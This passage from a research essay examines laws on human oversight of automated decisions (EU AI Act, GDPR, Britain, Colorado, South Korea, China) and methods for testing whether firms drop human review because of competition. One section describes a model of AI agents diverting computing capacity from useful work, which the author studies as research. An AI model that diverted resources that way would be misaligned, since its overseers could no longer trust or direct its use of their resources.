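The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education and access to essential services. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

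Article 14 requires a person to check each decision only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must themselves provide competent human oversight and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

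Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The wording of Article 14 did not change, so the score for the enacted law stays the same. For stand-alone systems, the score for the law in force remains zero for another 16 months.

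The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. A government with no competitors would have the same problem. This explanation could be a convenient one, but if the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU weakens or postpones Article 14 again, competition will become a more plausible cause.

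The same regulation shows why a test should score only the rules on human review. It softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI but also banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Because the first change loosens regulation and the second tightens it, a score for AI regulation as a whole might show no change.

### Britain, Colorado, South Korea and China

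The table compares the EU's rules in late 2026 with rules enacted elsewhere by early 2026. Later amendments would need their own scores.

| Law | When a person must be involved | Maximum penalty | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, GDPR Article 22** | Afterwards on request, and the firm needs a listed reason to leave people out | 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | Proposed loosening, not yet law |
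| **EU, AI Act Article 14** | Able to oversee the system during use; before action only for remote biometric identification | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Postponed in July 2026 |
| **Britain** | Afterwards on request; a listed reason is necessary only for sensitive data | 4% of turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher | Loosened in 2025 |
| **Colorado** | On appeal against an unfavourable decision, if technically feasible | $20,000 per violation | Postponed in 2025 |
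| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | Supervision of "high-impact" AI | 30 million won (about $20,000) | New duties from January 2026 |
| **China** | Afterwards, if the person refuses a fully automated decision | 5% of turnover or 50 million yuan in serious cases | New right from November 2021 |

Britain is the clearest case of loosening. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, British companies have been able to make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them object and give them access to a human reviewer. The older restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful" human involvement, so having someone sign off on decisions without reading them should not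 be enough to avoid the rules. Britain's total on the scoring scheme falls by just one point.

The EU limits how far Britain can loosen its rules, because it allows personal data to flow there freely only while it considers British protection adequate. This is a legal form of the Brussels effect. The Commission renewed the arrangement in December 2025, after Britain had passed its new rule, so pressure from the larger market did not prevent that change.

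The British bill entered Parliament in October 2024, and the Commission announced its simplification programme in February 2025. Britain passed its Act that June, and the Commission proposed its own loosening five months later. This sequence does not establish that the EU was following a competitor. Either side could have been watching the other, or both could have been responding to the same complaints from business.

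Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that gives people a right to appeal to a human against unfavourable decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, partly to give itself another session to revise the duties. Both companies and the federal government had put pressure on the state. A presidential executive order of December 2025 directed officials to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's in particular. If Colorado scales back its law, fear of losing business to Utah or Texas will be only one possible reason.

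South Korea and China moved towards more human involvement. China's privacy law gave people the right to refuse fully automated decisions that greatly affect their interests. South Korea added a similar right to its privacy law, in force since March 2024, and its AI Basic Act then required human supervision of high-impact systems. The South Korean government has promised not to impose fines under that Act for at least a year, so the tightening in January 2026 would appear in a database of enacted laws but not yet in a database of penalties.

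These changes go in both directions, so together they do not form a race to the bottom. Rights resembling Article 22 spread to countries that had lacked them, as the Brussels effect predicts. Since 2025, Britain, the EU and Colorado have loosened or postponed rules, as a race to the bottom would predict. Both trends are also consistent with governments worrying first about automated decisions and later about the cost of regulating them.

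### What earlier tests of regulatory competition found

Researchers have studied the same problem in pollution, labour and tax rules. They usually estimate an equation of this kind:

y = a + τ + ρR + βx

The variable y is the strictness of a jurisdiction's rule in a given year. R is the average strictness of its competitors' rules a year or more earlier, with more weight on closer competitors. The term a captures whatever is permanently different about the jurisdiction, τ captures changes that affect every jurisdiction in the same year, and x covers local conditions such as unemployment. The coefficient ρ measures how strongly the jurisdiction responds to its competitors. Suppose one rival with a weight of 0.7 cuts its strictness score by four points and another with a weight of 0.3 leaves its score unchanged. R then falls by 2.8 points, and if ρ is 0.5, the jurisdiction cuts its own score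 by 1.4 points.

In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries cut their tax rates by one percentage point on average, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. The response appeared only among countries that let capital move freely across their borders. This is strong evidence of competition, because countries that were copying a fashionable policy should have cut their rates whether or not capital could leave.

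The evidence on pollution offers less support for the idea of a race to the bottom. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) found that American states responded to their neighbours' environmental rules, usually within two to five years. States tightened their own rules when already strict neighbours became stricter, but changes in lax neighbours had no effect. David Konisky (2007) found that how vigorously states enforced federal pollution laws depended on enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, whether those competitors were stricter or laxer. In a race to the bottom, states would respond mainly to laxer competitors.

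Labour standards came closer to the pessimistic prediction. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries over 18 years and found that a country's standards fell when standards elsewhere fell. The pattern was clearer in labour practices than in labour laws, and strongest where standards were already weak. Scoring only statutes on human review could therefore miss a decline in oversight, because a government could leave its law unchanged but stop investigating companies that break it.

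### Applying the method to human review

Researchers can apply the method to oversight rules with two additions. They should estimate governments' responses to stricter and laxer competitors separately, as the pollution studies did. They should also compare decisions that firms can easily move abroad, such as moderating posts, with decisions tied to a place, such as awarding local welfare benefits. Governments competing for business would probably respond more strongly to each other's rules on the movable decisions, but the difference would probably be small if they are learning from each other that the software works.

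Nobody appears to have published such a test for rules on human review, and national laws offer too few cases for a convincing one. The tax study covered 21 countries for 18 years, but the EU's 27 members share the GDPR and the AI Act, so here they count largely as one jurisdiction. If five governments each changed their rule once and were equally likely to loosen or tighten it, all five would loosen by chance one time in 32 and move in the same direction one time in 16. Even complete agreement would therefore be modest evidence, and it is weaker still because real governments read each other's laws.

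State rules on health insurance in the US offer more cases. Some states already required a doctor to review any denial of coverage on medical grounds, and have recently added rules about AI. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from leaving these denials to software, and Arizona passed a similar requirement later that year. Following all fifty states for ten years would provide 500 annual observations. Researchers could weight each pair of states by how many insurers operate in both, then check whether a state relaxed its rule after its closest competitors did.

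These two laws are stricter than earlier rules, which is some evidence against a race. However, a state's insurance rules generally apply to policies sold there, so an insurer cannot escape them by moving its offices. States therefore risk losing less business by strictly regulating health claims than by strictly regulating work that a company can do from anywhere, and a study of health insurance could miss a race over that kind of work.

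## Attempts to fit the models to data

Surveys, logs, growth records and experiments each measure one part of competitive delegation. A model fitted to all of them could estimate how much of a rise in delegation is a response to rivals, and what a law protecting human review would change. Nobody appears to have published such a model. Several models of delegation use no real data. The models that do use real data mostly explain which firms adopt AI or robots, and leave out how firms respond to particular rivals.

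### Simulations with chosen values

*When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a 2026 system dynamics model, simulates an organisation that can spend limited resources on handing more work to AI or on understanding and redesigning that work first. If the organisation delegates too fast, hidden risks build up until managers impose restrictions. Across many combinations of parameter values, the simulations ended in safe growth, a backlash that centralised decisions, or heavy AI use with little benefit.

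These runs show what the assumptions can produce, but they don't measure how likely each outcome is at a real firm. The backlash still matters in designing a fitted model, because it leads a firm to tighten control for internal reasons, whatever its rivals are doing. Researchers who assumed that firms restore review only when their rivals do would mistake such a case for evidence about competition.

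*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) simulates a population that switches between using AI and working without it. A population counts as locked in if more than half still uses AI after 400 units of time. A researcher would need data showing whether a unit is closer to a day or a year before comparing the simulation with firms' records.

A simulation posted on an online forum starts from current figures, including measured progress in AI and spending on lobbying, and its author describes it as calibrated. It forecasts when AI companies' share of power will reach 60%, a threshold the author chose. The assumptions largely determine the forecast date, which moves from about 2031 to about 2041 depending on how fast AI replaces workers.

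### A complete procedure with invented data

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, give full instructions for estimating a model of one person's reliance on AI. The person has skill θ, between 0 and 1, and delegates a fraction p of tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. The expected loss, a score for how bad a piece of work is, is (1 − θ)² for the person and (1 − θₐ)² for the AI. From one batch of tasks to the next,

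change in θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Practice raises a person's skill, and delegation erodes it at a decay rate δ. The person delegates more when the AI does better work, and κ sets how quickly this reliance adapts.

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the procedure with invented data on four batches of 50 tasks.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch | Fourth batch |
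|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share delegated** | 20% | 24% | 30% | 38% |
| **Average loss on tasks done alone** | 0.0900 | 0.1024 | 0.1296 | 0.1600 |
| **Estimated skill** | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The AI's average loss is 0.04, so its skill is 1 − √0.04, or 0.80. The last row applies the same formula to the person's own work.

Between the first two batches, practice should have raised the person's skill by 0.050, but skill fell by 0.020, so decay must have removed 0.070. The decay term in the first equation is 0.0294 × δ, so δ is about 2.4. Fitting all three intervals together gives 2.38. Delegation rose by 0.04 between the same two batches, and the second equation predicts a rise of 0.008 × κ, so κ is about 5. Fitting all three intervals together gives 4.59.

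With these values, someone with a skill of 0.80 will drift towards delegating everything and losing the skill if they delegate more than about 10% of tasks, and will drift back to working alone if they delegate less. This threshold is no higher for less skilled people, so the invented person, who starts at 0.70 and delegates 20%, is on course to lose the skill.

Real data would be much noisier. If a person delegated each of 50 tasks with 20% probability, the observed share would typically be off by nearly 6 percentage points, more than the 4-point rise between the first two batches. People might also keep the easy tasks for themselves, which would make their skill look higher than it is. Huang and Vishnoi suggest giving them a random sample of tasks to do without AI. An insurer could likewise send its clerks some claims without the software's suggestion.

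The model also has no competing firms. Delegation rises because the AI does better work, and it would rise for the same reason at a monopoly. Even a perfect fit to insurers' records would therefore support the explanation that firms delegate because AI is cheaper and better, not that competition pushes them to. The procedure is more relevant to the prediction about reversals, because it could show whether clerks still have the skill to take decisions back from the AI.

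Huang and Vishnoi list results that would count against their model, such as finding that a person's position relative to the boundary does not predict later skill, or that better AI does not lower the boundary.

### Asking language models for parameter values

Pinter had no data on how much computing capacity AI agents divert from useful work, so he asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. The scenario was 10,000 identical British software firms over one year. He asked how much capacity the agents would divert if doing so created no risk of an economy-wide loss, how likely such a loss would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much of their income people would keep if the loss happened.

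The central answers were 1–6.5% for diversion, 0.5–2.5% for the probability of a loss and 80–90% for the income kept. Pinter converted these answers into parameters with simple formulas. For example, a 1% probability of a loss at 10% diversion implies a probability of about 0.2% at 2% diversion.

The economic model then predicted diversion of 1.01–6.63%, never more than 0.13 percentage points above what the language models had supplied. Low diversion was therefore more an input than a finding, as Pinter acknowledges. The calculation does show that, at these values, the shared risk hardly increases diversion.

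The less likely answers gave very different results. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which implied a 68% and an 83% chance of an economy-wide loss within the year. When Pinter combined unfavourable values from one response's ranges, the delegation model had three possible outcomes: agents diverted none of their capacity, about 8.5% of it, or about 28%.

Such answers can help researchers choose a range of values to try or decide how large a study should be, but they cannot replace observations. The four language models learned from overlapping text, so they may share mistakes that repeating the questions would not remove. The language models also disagreed about what counted as diversion. Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on actual diversion as a next step.

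To model competitive delegation, researchers could ask language models how strongly insurers might respond to each other, but even twelve similar answers would be poor evidence that insurers respond at all.

### Values taken from published data

Park and colleagues estimated how fast people lose skills from studies in which people used AI or other tools consistently. In one of their data sets, capability fell by 33% over five sessions, a decay rate of 0.079 per session. This rate depends on both how quickly unused skills fade and how much people delegated. Someone who delegated everything and whose unused skills faded at a rate of 0.079 would produce the same data as someone who delegated half and whose unused skills faded at 0.158. A firm with a different delegation share could not use the estimate without knowing which was true.

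*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) is closer to the layoff model. In its model, layoffs reduce spending, lower spending squeezes profit margins, and firms then automate more. The paper sets the rate at which new work appears so that it roughly offsets job losses when AI improves slowly, as in the past. It sets the strength of the feedback through profit margins at 0.30. The historical balance is weak evidence for that number, because the feedback would have had little effect while automation was slow. Firms whose margins fell for reasons unrelated to automation would provide better evidence, if researchers could observe whether they then automated more.

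Firooz and colleagues used more data to fit their model of AI and market concentration. They took 13 parameters from other studies or set them by assumption, then chose the remaining five to match five facts about the United States.

| Fact | Data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements that ask for AI skills | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in those advertisements relative to the fall in the price of AI | 0.125 | 0.128 |
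| Firms that use AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of workers employed by those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
| Wages of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

The model has five adjustable values and was fitted to five facts, so a close match is weak evidence for it. The largest mismatch matters for the paper's main forecast, because the fitted economy is at the predicted peak in concentration, while the real one would be just past it. The second fact is also uncertain, because the researchers used the price of graphics chips to measure the price of AI and estimated the last two years of prices by extrapolation.

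None of the five facts concerns how a firm reacts to a rival. Each firm in the model is too small for its choice to affect any other firm, so the model could fit all five facts perfectly without measuring competitive pressure.

### Humlum's model of robot adoption

The closest completed example of the work needed is Humlum's (2021) study of Danish factories, *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*. Humlum linked records of firms, workers and imported robots from 1995 to 2015, and used customs data to identify 454 cases in which a firm began using robots. He paired each of these firms with one in the same industry that had not bought robots but, over the previous three years, had similar sales and paid a similar share of its wages to production workers.

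After adoption, sales rose by about 20% relative to the paired firms. Spending on production workers' wages fell by about 20%, while spending on engineers and other technical staff rose by about 30%. Humlum used these differences to estimate how robots affect a firm's productivity and its need for each kind of worker.

The model then has to explain why so few firms bought robots. In each year, a firm compares the expected gain in future profits with a one-time cost. Part of the cost is common to all firms and falls over time, and part is specific to the firm. If P is the probability that a firm adopts robots that year, then

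ln(P/(1 − P)) = (expected gain − common cost)/ν

Here ν measures how much the firm-specific costs vary. Suppose the common cost exceeds the expected gain by 1 unit at a small firm and by 0.5 at a large one. If ν is 0.45, their chances of adopting are about 10% and 25%. If ν is 2, the chances are 38% and 44%, so size makes much less difference.

Two facts are therefore enough to estimate the costs. The pace at which robots spread determines the path of the common cost, and the size difference between adopters and other firms determines ν. By 2018, 31% of Danish manufacturers had robots, and they were 2.61 times as large as the rest. Setting ν to 0.45 reproduces that ratio. In the model, adopters would have been about six times as large as other firms if firm-specific costs had not varied. Humlum (2019), an earlier version with the same title, matched the same ratio with a ν of 0.384, so the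 estimate can be interpreted only within the version of the model that produced it.

Humlum also compared the model with facts that it was not fitted to. It produces an S-shaped spread of robots, although the common cost follows a smooth exponential path. It matches actual prices less closely. Robots cost about $600,000 on average, and installation typically triples the bill, to about 13% of a firm's sales, whereas the model implies 25%. Humlum plausibly interprets the difference as the cost of reorganising production, but it could also include anything else that the model leaves out.

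In this model, firms with robots expand at other firms' expense, but this competition makes robots less attractive to the others. As prices fall, a firm without robots sells less and has less output over which to spread the one-time cost of adopting them. The model therefore cannot produce a firm that buys robots out of fear of its rivals, and Humlum did not set out to test whether firms do this. A version for competitive delegation would replace the purchase of a robot with the date on which a firm stops checking a type of decision. It would also have to let rivals' choices raise or lower the expected gain.

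### Three causes behind one curve

A much smaller model is enough to show what the data would have to contain. Let D be the average delegation share in a market, weighted by each insurer's number of claims. It changes at a yearly rate of

dD/dt = (m + r + g)D(1 − D)

The rate m comes from cost saving, r from insurers' responses to rivals, and g from selection, meaning the faster growth of insurers that delegate more. The factor D(1 − D) makes D change slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. This form is exact for selection if each insurer delegates either all of its claims or none, but is a convenient assumption for the other two causes.

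In the solution, the log odds of delegation, ln(D/(1 − D)), rise by m + r + g every year. If the sum is 0.30, delegation rises from 20% to 53% in five years. The table shows three invented explanations of that rise. Its last column gives the delegation share after five years at an organisation that also starts at 20% but has no rivals, so only m applies.

| Explanation | m | r | g | Competitive market | No rivals |
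|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saving only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 53% | 53% |
| Mixed causes | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 53% | 36% |
| Mostly rivals | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 53% | 24% |

All three produce exactly the same curve for the competitive market in every year, so the curve alone cannot determine how to divide the 0.30.

### Measurements that separate the causes

Separating the terms of the sum requires other moments, the summary statistics that a fitted model has to reproduce. Researchers can estimate g from growth and closure records, because g is the difference in yearly growth between insurers that delegate and those that do not. They can estimate m from organisations without rivals, such as state monopolies in workplace-injury insurance.

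An experiment that gives firms news about their rivals can measure r more directly. Suppose an insurer raises its own delegation by φ points for every extra point it expects from its rivals. If its expectations are accurate, the response to rivals accounts for a fraction φ of the market's total rise, so r = φ(m + r + g).

The values below are invented, but the standard errors reflect how hard each quantity would be to measure. The standard error for organisations without rivals is large because few such organisations exist.

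| Measurement | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in log odds in competitive markets, m + r + g | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Yearly growth gap, g | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Yearly rise in log odds without rivals, m | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Response to news about rivals, φ | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Subtracting g and m from the total leaves 0.10 for r. If the errors are independent, the standard error of r is √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.05²), or about 0.057, and the 95% range runs from −0.01 to 0.21. Rivals would account for a third of the rise, but the data would also be compatible with rivals having no effect.

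The experiment gives 40%, with a range of 11% to 69%. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 37%, with a range of about 15% to 60%. Without a response to rivals, delegation would have reached about 39% in five years instead of 53%, so the response would account for about 14 points of the rise, with a range of roughly 5 to 22 points. Even with four good measurements, a researcher could say that rivals mattered but not whether they were a minor cause or the main one.

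These ranges include only sampling error. The subtraction assumes that m is the same with and without rivals. The Turkish study of robots suggests that m may differ, since higher wages had a larger effect in less concentrated industries. If competing insurers had a cost-saving rate of 0.21 instead of 0.16, the remainder attributed to rivals would halve to 0.05.

Having two estimates of the rivals' contribution gives some protection against such mistakes. Here they differ by 7 percentage points, well within their errors. If the experiment had given 90%, the gap would have been more than twice its standard error. That could have happened because managers had learned from the news that the software worked, in which case φ would overstate competitive pressure.

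The small model does not cover every theory of competition. In the baseline layoff model, the automation rate rises with the number of rivals but not with how much those rivals automate. Delegation could therefore start higher in competitive markets yet grow no faster than elsewhere. A researcher should compare starting levels as well as growth before concluding that competition has no effect.

The same equations could describe the share of decisions that take effect without a human check. Fitting them to that share would test more directly whether firms drop review, provided that all four measurements used the same definition.

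### Fitting a simulation with many firms

Real insurers differ in size, software and closeness to their rivals. An agent-based model can include these differences by simulating each insurer separately, but it usually has no formula like the one for D. Researchers can fit it using the method of simulated moments, which Humlum used to estimate the costs of robots.

They choose trial values for the parameters, simulate several thousand insurers, and calculate the same statistics from the simulation as from the real data. They then score the trial by

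J = Σ[(value in data − value in simulation)/standard error]²

and try other values until J is as small as possible. Dividing by the standard error gives more weight to the facts that the data measure precisely.

With the four invented measurements, the small model's best score is about 0.1 when m, r and g are all fitted, and about 10 when r has to be zero. If insurers did not respond to rivals, a difference larger than about 4 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. From the invented data, one would therefore reject an explanation in which insurers do not respond to rivals, at least if the rest of the model were right.

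Each simulation also involves chance, such as which insurers close. Researchers can average many runs and reuse the same random numbers for every set of parameter values, so that differences in scores come from the parameters, not chance. They should also change one parameter at a time to see which statistics it affects. If m and r affect every statistic in the same proportion, no search method can separate their effects.

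If one simulation takes a minute, a search of 100,000 trials would take 69 days on one computer. A common shortcut is to train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate, on perhaps 1,000 simulations and use it to predict the results of the others. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines surrogates with two automated search methods, genetic algorithms and particle swarms. A surrogate can be wrong about parameter values far from those it was trained on, so researchers should run the full simulation with the values they finally choose.

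Before using real data, researchers should check that the procedure can recover a known answer. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) runs this check on a method of estimating AI's effect on productivity. It simulates 20,000 firms in 40 industries, some of which adopt AI and some of which close after bad years. Each firm's results are calculated with and without AI under the same random shocks, so the true effect is known. For delegation, a researcher could simulate markets with no response to rivals (r = 0) and count how often the procedure finds one anyway.

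### Why early data cannot show where delegation will stop

In the small model, delegation eventually reaches 100%. Real delegation might stop earlier, for instance because the law requires a person to make some decisions. Modellers often add a ceiling K and estimate it from the S-curve so far, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about K.

Suppose delegation rises from 5% to 10% in three years. A curve with a ceiling of 30% and one with a ceiling of 90% can both pass through these two points. Between the points, the curves differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than survey error. By year 15, the first is at 29% and the second at 65%.

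Estimates of the speed of adoption also vary widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted S-curves to several measures of AI use. Nine yearly results from McKinsey's survey gave a growth rate of 0.25, while American job advertisements gave 0.13 and a midpoint in 2030. The paper's own model uses 0.85 for AI agents, on the grounds that they spread faster than AI in general but more slowly than the fastest-growing AI features in business software. Going from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling takes about 18 years at the survey rate, 34 at the job-advertisement rate and 5 at the rate used for agents.

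A forecast should therefore cover several ceilings, not only the one that fits best. Evidence other than the curve itself could narrow the range. For example, a researcher could count the claims that the law requires insurers to give to a person, or ask insurers which claims they would never give to software.

### When the software keeps improving

The small model treats m as constant, but a better claims program gives every insurer a new reason to delegate. In an extension, Huang and Vishnoi let the AI's skill rise over time. This moves the boundary between the two futures, so a person who would have kept practising with a weaker AI may end up delegating everything.

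A researcher who ignored such improvement would overestimate competitive pressure. Suppose better software doubles m from 0.16 to 0.32, g stays at 0.04, and insurers still match a third of their rivals' rise. The total rate becomes 0.54, of which 0.18 comes from rivals. If the researcher still used the old value of m, they would attribute 0.34 to rivals, almost twice the true figure.

One remedy is to measure m in organisations without rivals during the same years as the other quantities. Another is to test each new version of the software on the same set of old claims and let m depend on that version's error rate and price. The software must not have been trained on those claims, or its error rate may be misleadingly low.

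### Testing on other industries and later years

Researchers should also leave some data out of the fitting and try to predict them. It would be better to leave out a whole industry or the latest years than a random tenth of insurers, which would be too easy to predict because the remaining insurers in the same markets faced the same wages, laws and software. For instance, researchers could fit a model to insurance claims and small business loans, then use it to predict how quickly online shops stop checking refund decisions, given only the shops' costs and number of rivals.

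The model should predict better than simple alternatives, such as assuming that last year's growth in log odds will continue. Its margins of error should also be the right size, so if it gives 95% ranges for 20 industries, about 19 of the results should fall inside them. If only 14 do, the ranges are too narrow, even if the predictions are good on average.

The three explanations in the earlier table would forecast the same average delegation, so the held-out data must also include a case where rivals' behaviour changed for a separate reason. Suppose a new law keeps most insurers in one state at 20% delegation for five years but exempts one of them. If the exempt insurer's software improves as software does elsewhere, the cost-saving explanation predicts that this insurer will reach 53% delegation, the mixed one 36% and the one dominated by rivals 24%. Researchers should publish these forecasts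 before the five years are over, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the result.
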